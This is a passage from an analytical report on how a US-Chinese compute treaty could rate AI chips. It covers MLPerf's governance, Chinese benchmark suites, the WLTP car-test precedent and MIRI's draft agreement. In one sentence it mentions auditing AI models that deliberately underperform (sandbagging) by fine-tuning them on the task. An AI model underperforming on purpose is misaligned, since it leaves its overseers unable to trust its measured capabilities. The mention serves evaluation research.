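Under the 2023 thresholds, a designer could keep TPP at the H20's level and raise memory bandwidth as far as the technology allowed. The 2026 criterion limits both, which constrains a designer far more. A chip just below both limits could do about 1,310 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and move 6.5 TB/s, and would rate 1.33 on compute-bound work and 1.94 on memory-bound work. The criterion still doesn't limit memory capacity or the links between chips, and both matter for the largest mixture-of-experts models and for agents with long contexts.

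## Who chooses the reference workloads

The companies that compete in MLPerf also choose its workloads, through the working groups of MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf. Engineers from a few chip makers and large users do most of the work in these groups.

### From proposal to frozen rules

Each working group, such as training or inference, starts by deciding how many workloads it can handle in the coming round. Members then propose subject areas to add or drop, such as speech or video, and the group votes if it can't agree within one or two meetings. A task force picks a model, a dataset and a quality target, ideally within two months. An advisory board of specialists approves the proposal, rejects it or asks for changes, and the working group makes the final decision. MLPerf gives this timetable for training:

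| Weeks before the deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 | Decide how many workloads the group can handle |
| 26 | Choose the subject areas |
| 24 | Task force and advisory board begin work |
| 20 | Advisory board signs off and the model is final |
| 16 | Reference code complete, apart from bug fixes |
| 12 | Reference convergence points due |
| 4 | No more changes to the code |

The inference group freezes its model 14 weeks before the deadline and its code 9 weeks before. In 2020, both suites froze their workloads 12 weeks ahead and their code and rules 6 weeks ahead, according to slides from MLPerf (2021). The longer schedule gives entrants more time to prepare, but the models are older when the results appear.

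Outsiders can influence the choice mainly through the advisory board. However, the rules require working groups only to "try their hardest" to consult people who don't submit results, and some groups don't need a board. The groups also have some freedom over the limit of two new workloads per round. The April 2026 inference round had five new models, so the group had either changed the limit or set it aside.

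For each workload, the task force writes reference code, a plain version that entrants then rewrite for their own chips. The training rules in MLCommons' *Contributing* require this code to run without error on one of four approved machines, three with Nvidia GPUs and one with AMD GPUs. The task force trains the model many times from different random starts and plots accuracy against the amount of training. It sets the target accuracy just after the curve bends. Early in a run, accuracy changes too fast and erratically to make a stable target. Late in a run, the curve is almost flat, so a tiny difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in time.

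Members influence these details too. In a checklist, MLCommons suggests that task-force leads ask working-group members which batch sizes to include, so that the reference covers the sizes entrants plan to use. For GPT-OSS 20B, the small mixture-of-experts model in the training suite, the task force came from AMD, Nvidia and NIT University. MLCommons says it built the reference on AMD's own training library and set the quality target using runs on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200. Entrants write their own code, so using AMD's library doesn't slow down other chips. But a company with a different kind of chip has to find out for itself, with the deadline approaching, whether the recipe works on that chip.

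### Who may vote

MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual dues of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for smaller ones, plus a joining fee of the same amount. It gives notice of an increase from June 2025. Academics join free and can vote. Government bodies and non-profit organisations pay the same dues as companies of their size but can join only as observers, without a vote. Only members may submit results to MLPerf, according to slides from MLCommons.

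The members elect the working-group chairs and the board. In 2024 they re-elected every director who stood (Kanter, 2024, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*). Seven of the ten directors listed in MLCommons' *Leadership* work for companies that design AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Intel, Meta, Qualcomm, Graphcore and Alibaba. The others are a Harvard professor, the founder of a small company that speeds up inference, and David Kanter, the head of MLPerf. AMD has no one on the board, though one of its engineers co-chairs the inference group.

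### Who led the April 2026 round

After Inference v6.0, Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, thanked the people who had built each new workload and named their employers.

| Workload | Employer of the task-force chair | Employers of others named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 interactive | Nvidia | Nvidia, AMD |
| Qwen3-VL (images and text) | Nvidia | Nvidia, Shopify |
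| Wan 2.2 (video) | Nvidia and Krai (joint chairs) | None |
| DLRMv3 (recommendation) | Meta | None |
| YOLOv11 (object detection) | Dell | AMD |

Nvidia engineers chaired or co-chaired the work on every language, vision-language and video model in the round. Krai, the other co-chair on video, is a small company that specialises in benchmarking and tuning AI systems.

The data and models came from companies with interests of their own. Shopify supplied product listings and an engineer for the vision-language test, and Meta contributed engineering for DLRMv3. The object-detection model belongs to Ultralytics, whose chief executive praised the benchmark in MLCommons's announcement. These partners know their field and have real data, which MLPerf's founders often lacked. But Meta's recommendation systems may not be typical, and Ultralytics benefits when chip vendors tune their software for its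 model.

Only Nvidia entered all the new models and scenarios in that round, but this is weak evidence that its engineers steered the choice towards workloads its chips run well. An AMD engineer helped to build the DeepSeek-R1 scenario and co-chaired the whole working group, yet AMD skipped that scenario. Nvidia may have more engineers to spare for chairing task forces and preparing entries.

### For and against leaving the choice to vendors

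The strongest reason to let vendors choose is that few other organisations could do the work. Setting a quality target for a large model means training it many times on hardware worth millions of dollars, and developing the GPT-3 test took more computation than training GPT-3 once. Frank Han of Dell, the other co-chair of the inference group, said members had given an "unprecedented amount of engineering effort and IP" to the April round. Without those contributions, MLCommons would have to pay for the work out of its dues. A hundred large companies paying the listed rate would bring in $9 million a year, which would pay for little training of frontier-sized models.

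Rivalry also keeps vendors in check. If Nvidia proposes a workload that suits only its own chips, AMD and Google have the knowledge and the motive to object. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* attributes the tests' fairness to this variety of members. AMD (2026) argues that a suite many companies govern together deserves more trust than one controlled by a single organisation that reveals little about its methods. AMD helped define the workloads and rules of MLPerf Endpoints, so it is defending a process it influences.

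But rival vendors only check each other where their interests conflict. They all sell new chips, so they all gain from workloads on which new chips far outperform old ones, and none has much reason to argue for a test that is fair to a five-year-old GPU. They look for entries that are faster than the rules allow, but have no reason to look for entries that are slower than they could be. A country under a cap on computing power would want its chips to look slow, so a treaty could not rely on rival vendors to catch understated performance, the most likely form of cheating.

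Customers have little say unless they are also large technology companies, although AMD writes that benchmark methods increasingly shape which systems buyers shortlist and purchase. The most damaging faults in MLPerf's record are omissions rather than obvious favours to one vendor. It had no large language model until 2023 and no sparse language model in its training suite until 2026. Vendors presumably knew from their customers that use of these models was growing. Giving customers a vote might have got the models added sooner, but developing a repeatable test would still have required the vendors' engineers.

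### Why a public reference needs open weights

In MLPerf's closed division, all entrants run the same model on their own hardware, so each needs a copy of the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, so none of those models can serve as a reference for inference. If a training test needs a checkpoint, MLCommons also requires that checkpoint to stay available until the test is retired and for a year after its last use.

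Pretraining is a partial exception because it can start from random weights. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but MLPerf was able to use the model for two years because the published paper described the design in enough detail to rebuild it. Developers of closed models now publish much less about their designs.

A developer could disclose only the dimensions of a closed model and let MLPerf use random numbers as its weights. The matrix multiplications would take about as long as in the real model. But the answers would be meaningless, so testers could not tell whether a low-precision number format had made them less accurate. Expert routing and speculative decoding would also be unrealistic.

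A reference model for rating chips need not be as capable as the best closed models, as long as it loads the hardware the same way. Open models may well do this, since all developers face the same hardware limits, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Google's published breakdown of the work on its TPUs shows that a company can reveal a good deal about its workloads without releasing a model.

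Many of the references in 2024 and 2025 were Meta's Llama models. In 2026, Chinese developers supplied many of them instead. DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen and Wan models) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) developed at least nine of the language, vision-language and video models that MLPerf added or updated that year. Two are American, both GPT-OSS models from OpenAI.

These models do not necessarily favour Chinese chips. Designers usually fit a model to the chips they have, and DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s. The Chinese developers also seem to have had little influence over the tests. Their licences let MLPerf use the models without their help, and Kanter's list of people who built the April workloads includes nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

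### Chinese chips in MLPerf

Chinese chips did appear in earlier rounds. Alibaba entered its Hanguang 800 in the first inference round in 2019. MLCommons (2021) lists Inspur, Lenovo and Nettrix, which build servers around other companies' chips, among the submitters to Training v1.0. It also lists a joint team from Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University, which apparently used Huawei's Ascend 910. In September 2022 the Shanghai company Biren entered its BR104 in the inference suite as a preview, since the chip was not yet on general sale. Moffett AI, a smaller Chinese chip maker, also took part in that round.

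By 2026, Chinese accelerator makers had stopped submitting results to MLCommons. None is among the 24 submitters it names for Training v6.0. None took part in the previous training round, which insideHPC covered, or in the April inference round, where Lenovo was the only mainland Chinese company.

US export law is part of the explanation. American companies need a licence to supply controlled technology to any organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added several Biren companies. Listed companies may join MLCommons, but its *Join Our Community* bars them from taking part in the non-public review of results, chairing working groups and sitting on the board. MLPerf reviews its results in private, so a listed company apparently can't complete the normal process for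 entering results.

MLCommons notifies the US antitrust authorities when its membership changes. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2023) records that Huawei withdrew that autumn. By December 2024, Huawei had rejoined, the server maker IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group, had joined, and Inspur and xFusion had left (Department of Justice, 2025). Moffett AI had withdrawn by August 2025 (Department of Justice, another notice, 2025), and Alibaba and Nettrix had withdrawn by the end of October (Department of Justice, 2026). MLCommons still listed an Alibaba Cloud engineer as a director in December 2025.

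Cerebras, SambaNova and Tenstorrent, all North American chip makers, left MLCommons over the same period, so the Entity List can't explain every departure. The cost of membership and of preparing entries may have put off smaller companies everywhere. A Chinese chip maker may also prefer not to publish a high score that US officials could cite to justify tighter controls.

SPEC, the older consortium for processor benchmarks, ran into the same law and got part of it changed. Lange explains in *SPEC Advocacy to Clarify U.S. Position on Inclusive Approach to Global Technology* that SPEC had 12 Chinese member companies and had to stop developing its server efficiency test, SERT, with those on the list. The rules exempted work on standards but defined a standard too narrowly to cover a benchmark. SPEC set up a separate international group, hired a former Commerce Department official and lobbied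 alongside the European Commission and others. SPEC (2025) announced in June that listed companies could return.

The change covers only work on SERT, which is backed by an international standard (ISO/IEC 21836). Regulators in China, the European Union, Japan and the United States already use SERT, which gave governments a reason to keep Chinese companies involved. MLPerf has no comparable role in regulation, but the case still suggests that the main obstacle to a joint US-Chinese benchmark is legal rather than technical.

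### China's own suites

Chinese institutions have built at least four suites of their own.

| Suite | Sponsor | Main dates | Workloads | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBench | BenchCouncil, led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Released 2019, training version described in 2021 | Tasks from internet services, such as search ranking and translation | Published measurements on Nvidia GPUs |
| AIPerf | Tsinghua University and Peng Cheng Laboratory | Described in 2020, followed by a ranking of machines | Automatic search for a good image classifier | Nvidia and Huawei Ascend |
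| AISBench | China Electronics Standardization Institute | Industry standard 2021, national standard 2024 | Training and inference on AI servers, later language models | Includes Huawei Ascend |
| FlagPerf | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Joined the academy's FlagOpen software project in 2023 | Vision, speech and language models | Nvidia, Kunlunxin, Iluvatar CoreX and others |

AIBench resembles early MLPerf. Its developers worked with 17 companies, mostly Chinese internet firms, to find out which tasks the companies ran, and settled on 19 training tasks. They then picked three (image classification, object detection and learning to rank search results) to rank machines with less computation. This method is more systematic than MLPerf's because the developers measured how each task loaded the chip before choosing the subset. But the tasks predate large language models.

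AIPerf avoids choosing a fixed model at all. The machine under test searches for a neural network that classifies images well, training many candidates at once, and the score is the number of operations per second it achieves along the way. Like the supercomputer test Linpack, the work can grow with the machine. The paper describing AIPerf reports 56.1 trillion operations per second on 32 Nvidia T4s and 194.53 thousand trillion on 4,096 Ascend 910s. The Ascend was therefore 27 times as fast per chip, although its peak throughput in 16-bit arithmetic is only about four times the T4's. Number formats and software must account for much of the difference, so the result is a poor rating of the two chips. (Nvidia has since released an unrelated test program with the same name.)

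AISBench is the closest of the four to an official rating because its sponsor belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and a national standard sets out how to test AI servers. Its developers have also released a tool that tests how fast and accurately a system serves language models. Engineers who run models on Huawei's Ascend chips use this tool.

FlagPerf covers the widest range of Chinese chips. Each maker contributes code that adapts the common workloads to its own hardware, and Nvidia GPUs provide a baseline. The United States added FlagPerf's sponsor, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to the Entity List in March 2025, so American chip makers would need legal advice before helping to run or extend the benchmark. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* reports that the academy called the listing a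 mistake and demanded to be removed. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* reports that the same batch included six Inspur subsidiaries.

A chip's MLPerf score can't be converted into a score on any of these suites, because the models, rules and accuracy targets differ. Even when a Chinese suite includes Nvidia GPUs, the comparison may favor the Chinese chips, because Nvidia's engineers tune the software for MLPerf but may not have done so for that suite.

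### Privately run benchmarks

A company that only publishes tests has no chip to favour, but it still needs income, hardware and expert help. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and does custom benchmarking for companies, some of which make products it ranks. Its *AA-AgentPerf* says that accelerator companies, inference providers, developers and buyers influenced its agent test. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) claims that Artificial Analysis developed the test with Nvidia. That article appears to be machine-written, and Artificial Analysis' page mentions no such partnership, so the claim needs better evidence.

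Most of the test's data are private, so outsiders can't check whether the choice of sessions favours anyone. Vendors that take part also have an advantage over those that don't, because Artificial Analysis can configure a system itself when its vendor doesn't enter, as Callahan reports it did with AMD's MI355X.

SemiAnalysis publishes its code and test data, but it depends on vendors for its inference tests. Nvidia, AMD and cloud companies have supplied the machines, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD have helped tune the software. SemiAnalysis also sells research to investors in these companies. A wrong result would damage its reputation with those customers, so it has a reason to be accurate, but they pay for news about the latest chips and have little interest in stable ratings of old ones.

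A private benchmark can change quickly because one company controls it. Artificial Analysis had results from an agent test five months before MLPerf published any for data centres. That control would be a drawback in a treaty, since the company could change or drop a test without asking the countries that relied on it.

### A test that governments agreed on

Governments have already negotiated a reference workload for cars, which their own industries build. The workload is a fixed pattern of speeds that a driver follows on a rolling road in a laboratory while the car maker measures fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. The European Union has used the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) for these measurements since 2017.

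The WLTP replaced the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), whose urban part dates from 1970. Hardly any driver would accelerate as gently and steadily as the old cycle required. Its rules also let manufacturers test a car without its optional equipment, with a fully charged battery and in a warm laboratory, and declare a CO2 figure 4 per cent below the measured one.

| | NEDC | WLTP cycle for most cars |
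|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Time at a standstill | 24 per cent | 13 per cent |

A 2018 study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official CO2 figures for cars with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. Real emissions exceeded the official figure by 8 per cent for cars new in 2001 and by 39 per cent for those new in 2017. The official average for new cars in the EU fell by 30 per cent over that period, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 118.5. Adding the gap gives about 184 and 165 grams, so real emissions fell by only about 10 per cent. The test had hardly changed, and most of the apparent progress came from carmakers fitting cars to it and using the gaps in its rules.

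Work on a replacement began in 2007 at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. Instrumented cars in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States recorded about 765,000 km of ordinary driving. The engineers divided the recordings into short trips between stops, grouped them by speed and weighted each region by its traffic. They then looked for a combination of real trips that matched the pooled data in how often each pairing of speed and acceleration occurred. Their measure of mismatch was the chi-squared statistic:

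χ² = Σ (share in the cycle − share in the data)² / share in the data

The sum covers every pairing of speed and acceleration, and a lower value means a more representative cycle. Finally, they tried the candidate cycles on rolling roads and smoothed the parts that drivers could not follow. Cars with very weak engines, which are common in India, got slower cycles of their own.

The forum adopted the procedure in March 2014 as Global Technical Regulation No. 15. Car makers' associations supplied data and experts, but only governments voted. Under the agreement that governs these regulations, a single vote against would have blocked adoption. A country that votes in favour must start its own adoption process but doesn't have to complete it. The pooled cycle was a compromise that matched no single country's roads. The EU applied the WLTP to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a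 year later, about ten years after work began. Japan adopted it without the fastest section. The United States kept its own tests, although it had contributed driving data. China used the WLTP cycle for its pollution limits but in 2019 published another cycle based on Chinese traffic, with an average speed of only 29 km/h.

The EU had set its CO2 targets up to 2020 in terms of the old cycle, so it had to convert results from the new test. It used simulation software to estimate, from each car's WLTP results, what the car would have emitted on the NEDC. A single conversion factor would have been unfair because the two tests differed by more for some cars than for others.

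Manufacturers then had a reason to report high emissions on the new test, because the EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from each maker's 2020 WLTP emissions, and a higher starting figure would make those targets easier to meet. In July 2018 the European Commission reported that makers were declaring WLTP figures on average 4.5 per cent above their own measurements, and that some had tested cars with a depleted battery or with the stop-start system switched off. The EU responded by basing the later targets on measured values instead of declared ones.

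The new test narrowed the gap considerably at first. ICCT estimated from German drivers' records that cars new in 2018 emitted about 8 per cent more on the road than under the WLTP. By 2022 the figure had risen to 14 per cent. The gap grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year, almost as fast as under the old test, though the two studies used different samples.

The EU also required new cars to carry a meter that records their actual fuel consumption. For cars first registered in 2021, the Commission found a gap of 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel. These figures are more reliable than ICCT's, which come from drivers who choose to log their fuel and may drive more economically than most. The meters show that a gap remains, but it is well below the 39 per cent of 2017.

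The same meters showed a much larger error for plug-in hybrids, which emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. That figure combines a result on battery power with one on the engine, and it was based on the assumption that owners would charge their cars and drive on electricity far more than they did. The EU has since decided to lower the assumed share of electric driving in two steps, from 2025 and 2027.

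## How a treaty's reference workloads could be updated

Governments took about ten years to replace Europe's driving cycle, and most AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner. A treaty that rated chips by reference workloads would therefore need a faster procedure for updating them. Published proposals rate chips on peak throughput instead, so they have no workloads to update.

No government is close to signing such a treaty. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed pacing AI development concedes that a verifiable US-Chinese limit may not be achievable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, a general-purpose capability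 for which states compete over chips, factories and talent. Even if that is right, rival states will still want to know how much computing power the other side has.

### How published proposals rate chips

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as 989 teraFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, or a TPP of 15,824. The draft requires owners to place any connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. It also requires approval for training runs of more than 10²² operations and bans those of more than 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit numbers at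 half their peak speed would need a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues chose operations per second because they consider it the most relevant property of a chip. They accept that memory matters in training, but think it matters less. That was a fair judgement for pretraining, but it is harder to defend for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of decode.

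The H20 shows the size of the gap. Under a limit on summed TPP, an owner could keep 106 H20s together without monitoring. They would have the memory bandwidth of 127 H100s. On a reinforcement-learning job that spends 70 per cent of its time on decode when run on H100s, they would do the work of about 41 H100s.

MIRI has since changed the definition for a different reason. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could train a model over the internet on many small groups of chips, each below the limit. MIRI therefore extended monitoring to any group with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such a secret network and requires five times as many sites. The new limit also happens to restrict the H20, because an owner can now keep only 13 of them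 together without monitoring, with the combined bandwidth of 15.5 H100s. Another version of the draft, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory limit and puts the H100 at 990 teraFLOP/s.

Short number formats cause a further problem because TPP gives a chip no extra credit for them, while the limit on training counts every operation at least once, however short the numbers. Seven B200s come to just under 16 H100-equivalents by TPP. They would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a year in 4-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which is half the time that 16 H100s need in 8-bit arithmetic (leaving the memory limit aside). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, also does not adjust for number format when it estimates how much computation a training run used. How much this matters depends on whether developers can train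 good models in such short formats. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress expected that some might exploit Blackwell's low-precision features in 2026 but found no evidence that anyone had done so at scale.

Researchers also use the H100-equivalent as a statistical unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* applies it to the computing power that leading developers use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch's world total for January 2026, which Epoch built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. National shares also depend on the unit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 per cent to China. But Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes orders from three Chinese firms for over 1.3 million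 H20s, which rate very low on arithmetic speed. Those chips would count as about 194,000 H100-equivalents on compute-bound work and 1.55 million on memory-bound work, a difference of about 9 per cent of Epoch's world total.

Other proposals avoid the unit. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a draft American rule from March 2026 that reportedly sets its tiers by number of chips: under 1,000, up to 100,000, up to 200,000 and above. A chip count is easy to check, but it encourages buyers to fill each tier with the fastest chips they can get.

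AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes regulating how AI companies divide their computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70 per cent of it on serving outside customers. The chip rating doesn't affect this share if all the company's chips are the same, but it does if the fleet is mixed. A company with 50,000 H100s and 50,000 H20s that puts all its H20s on customer work could keep about 17,000 H100s for other purposes if auditors rate chips on training, or about 33,000 if they rate them on decode.

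There appears to be no published proposal to rate chips by measuring them on workloads, so the analysis below is based on precedents and arithmetic. No government or institute has proposed it as a plan.

### Who may revise the rating

Scher and colleagues divide the power to change the treaty between a technical body and an Executive Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously. The technical body proposes changes to definitions, and either council member can veto them. Amendments to the main articles need the consent of both members, and other countries can only recommend them. The council also holds a review conference every three years, which the drafters think may be too long an interval.

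The technical body's Director-General can act faster in an emergency, but can change only the training limits, the size of chip group that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. Any such change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The Director-General cannot change the definition of an H100-equivalent this way. If a new chip turned out to be badly underrated, the Director-General could cut the monitoring limit for all chips from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 overnight, but could not correct that chip's rating.

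The draft also has inspectors rerun workloads that data-centre operators have declared, to confirm that the chips are doing what the operators said. These reruns aren't meant to measure speed, but a treaty with this provision would already have people, machines and access for running tests.

### The incentive to score low

Vendors want their chips to score high, but a state under a treaty cap wants low scores because a lower rating lets it own more chips. Carmakers acted on a similar incentive when they declared high CO2 emissions on Europe's new test to make later targets easier to meet.

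MLPerf's checks are meant to catch inflated scores, so a slow run would pass all of them. To score low, a state's engineers could reduce the clock speed, choose a small batch or not spend months improving the code. None of this breaks a rule, and an auditor who reran the test would get the same slow result.

A state could have more than halved the H20's rating on that workload by submitting the 320 tokens per second measured before LMSYS's software work instead of the 703 measured after it.

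Chip makers in a capped country would have a reason to want low scores, because their customers at home would prefer chips that do more work than the rating suggests. But makers that export also need good published results to win orders abroad. Makers are therefore most likely to understate the performance of chips they sell only at home.

A rival state wants to expose understatement but needs a way to show that the chip can run faster. A simple first check is to compare the declared result with the roofline bound. Liu's cluster of H20s reached 81 per cent of its listed memory bandwidth, so a declared result at 30 per cent of the bound would call for an explanation. A low result would not prove bad faith, because immature software and slow links between chips can also cause one.

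A rival's engineers could also tune the code themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests a comparable test for AI models that deliberately underperform, in which auditors fine-tune the model on the task and see whether its score jumps. For a chip, the rival's engineers would need machines, documentation and several months. They can buy or rent an H100, but a state that makes its own chips might refuse to hand over the documentation, since it would reveal how the chips work.

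Records from working data centres are harder to fake than test results. A state can slow its chips for a week of tests, but if it slows them every day it loses the computing power it was trying to hide. Inspectors who check declared workloads could note how fast the chips complete them and compare those speeds with the rating. Operators would object that the records reveal their customers and methods, so inspectors might have to leave with only a speed and a description of the model.

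### Two states and one revision

Suppose State A holds 100,000 H100s, State B holds 400,000 H20s, and a treaty limits each state to 150,000 H100-equivalents. This example uses the H20's compute-bound rating of 0.15 as its rating for training and its memory-bound rating of 1.19 as its rating for decode. The parties can combine the two ratings in several ways.

| Basis of the rating | State A | State B |
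|---|---|---|
| Training only | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Harmonic mean of training and decode | 100,000 | 106,000 |
| Geometric mean of training and decode | 100,000 | 169,000 |
| Arithmetic mean of training and decode | 100,000 | 269,000 |
| Decode only | 100,000 | 478,000 |

If the treaty starts with training alone, State B has room for another 600,000 H20s. If the parties then switch to the geometric mean, State B is 19,000 over the limit and has to retire about 45,000 chips, even though the chips themselves haven't changed. Both sides can calculate this before they meet, so State A will call the revision overdue and State B will find technical reasons to oppose it.

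They would also disagree about the weights. If training has weight w and decode has the rest, the H20's rating is

0.15^w × 1.19^(1 − w)

Moving one percentage point of weight from training to decode adds about 2 per cent to State B's total. State B counts as the larger power whenever training has less than about 75 per cent of the weight, so the engineers who choose the weights would in effect decide which country is ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues more broadly that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the lead or who sets the thresholds.

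Even the type of average matters enough for the parties to dispute. The harmonic mean has a practical meaning, since it gives the H20's overall speed on a job that an H100 would divide equally between training and decode. The geometric mean has a different advantage, which is that the choice of reference chip does not affect how the states compare. The arithmetic mean makes State B 2.7 times as large as State A if the H100 is the reference, but only 1.06 times as large if the H20 is. The geometric mean gives 1.69 in both cases, so the parties would not need to negotiate over the reference chip.

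### Workloads fixed in the treaty text

The simplest option is to list the models, data and rules in the treaty itself. Each state then knows how its chips will count for as long as the treaty lasts, and nobody can change the measure to hurt a rival. Linpack has kept supercomputers comparable in this way since 1993. A treaty workload could also be made larger for larger machines, as Linpack is.

Making the reference workloads larger does not keep them representative when the type of work changes. A list taken from MLPerf in 2022 would have had no test of decode, so it would have given the H20 a low rating for its whole working life. A fixed list also gives chip designers years to tailor chips to it, as Nvidia did with the export limits.

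Correcting a treaty's text would be difficult. Scher and colleagues point out that states have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or formally amended the Outer Space Treaty. The text could fail through what legal scholars call the "governance misspecification problem". An abstract published alongside *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes this as the failure of rules that rely on a proxy when careless drafting or new technology makes the proxy stop working.

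The parties could give the list of reference workloads an expiry date, so that a state that benefits from the old workloads cannot keep them by refusing to negotiate. This pressures both sides to agree on a new list, but if the talks fail, the treaty would still have a cap but no way to measure compliance with it.

### An annex revised by a technical body

The reference workloads could be listed in an annex, which can be changed without reopening the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Scher and colleagues note that the convention makes administrative and technical changes easier to adopt than amendments, and suggest that an AI agreement could borrow its wording. If the process works well, specialists would replace a workload within months of a change in real use and diplomats would be informed afterwards.

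The history of MIRI's memory limit gives some idea of how quickly reference workloads could be updated. A researcher studying distributed training found a gap in the draft's definition and got it changed within six months of the draft's publication. But the draft did not bind any state, and no one had to give up any chips.

A change to the H20's rating is technical only in form because real chips are at stake, and State B would veto it. Adding voters would not necessarily help, because a great power could leave a treaty that let others outvote it on such a matter. The MIRI draft allows withdrawal with twelve months' notice, though the departing state must first give up its large clusters.

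State B might accept a higher rating in return for a higher cap. An annex would therefore work best for changes that barely affect either total, such as swapping one dense model for another of the same design, and for changes the parties can offset against each other. Most changes in a typical year could still be of these two kinds.

### An industry suite's current version

A treaty could refer to whatever version of MLPerf or a similar suite is current. The engineering would cost governments little, and the workloads would be reasonably up to date, since new language models have mostly entered MLPerf's inference suite within nine months of release. Negotiators would also avoid arguing over context lengths and delay limits that they are unlikely to understand.

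They would still need an overall number, which neither MLPerf nor SemiAnalysis publishes for its suite. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* explains that the chip's speed on language models depends on the model, the software framework, the number format and the speed each user requires, so the company publishes a set of curves. A treaty body would have to choose one point on each curve and weight the models, which would reopen the argument over State B's total.

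Using MLPerf for a treaty would also change how the suite is run. Vendors now enter MLPerf because high scores help them sell. If the same scores counted toward their country's cap, a government might tell them to submit slow results or not to enter at all. Chinese accelerator makers already stay away for other reasons. Governments would also care which workloads were chosen. American companies are prominent in MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, and China is unlikely to let them decide how its chips count.

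The treaty could avoid some of this by adopting the workloads, ignoring the published results, and having inspectors run the tests themselves. The parties could also adopt each new version after a delay, with a right to reject it. That would bring the veto back, but new workloads would take effect unless a state objected publicly and gave its reasons.

### Workloads drawn from usage data

The parties could agree on a published rule for deriving workloads from what data centres run, rather than on the workloads themselves. Every two years, say, the technical body would collect data on typical batch sizes, context lengths, and the share of accelerator time spent on pretraining, reinforcement learning, prefill and decode. It would then use the rule to turn these data into tests and weights, much as engineers built the WLTP car test from recorded journeys.

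The usage data needed to update the reference workloads exist, at least in principle. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In a summary of that plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified, and the inspectors doing that verification could also sample usage.

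However, the states under the cap would supply the usage figures. Suppose that States A and B each actually spend half their time on training, and that the rule averages their shares. State B's total is then 169,000 H100-equivalents. If State B reports 70 per cent training instead, the average rises to 60 per cent and its total falls to 137,000. Misreporting that one number would give it room for another 32,000 H100-equivalents under the cap, so inspectors would have to check usage as carefully as they check the chips.

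Accurately reported usage data can also mislead, because people use chips for what the chips do well. A country with mostly H20s will run a lot of decode, so its usage data raises the weight of decode and therefore the rating of its own chips. A country that bought compute-heavy chips shifts the weights the other way. Rating each country's chips on its own usage would be no better, because the same chip would have different ratings in different countries and its owner could change the workload after the count.

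A treaty's reference workloads may not need to represent ordinary use. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models but restricts the training of new ones, so the right workload for that purpose is the training run the parties fear most, even if it takes up a tiny share of the world's accelerator time. A treaty meant to limit how many AI agents a country can run would need to give decode far more weight. The parties would have to agree on the treaty's purpose before choosing workloads, because usage data can't determine that purpose.

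### Peak specifications without workloads

Rating chips on specifications, as MIRI's draft does, avoids all these arguments about workloads. An inspector can check a chip's design and test a few samples. Software quality doesn't affect the rating, so a state that wants a low score can't get one by using poor software. This is a considerable advantage, and probably why every detailed proposal starts with specifications.

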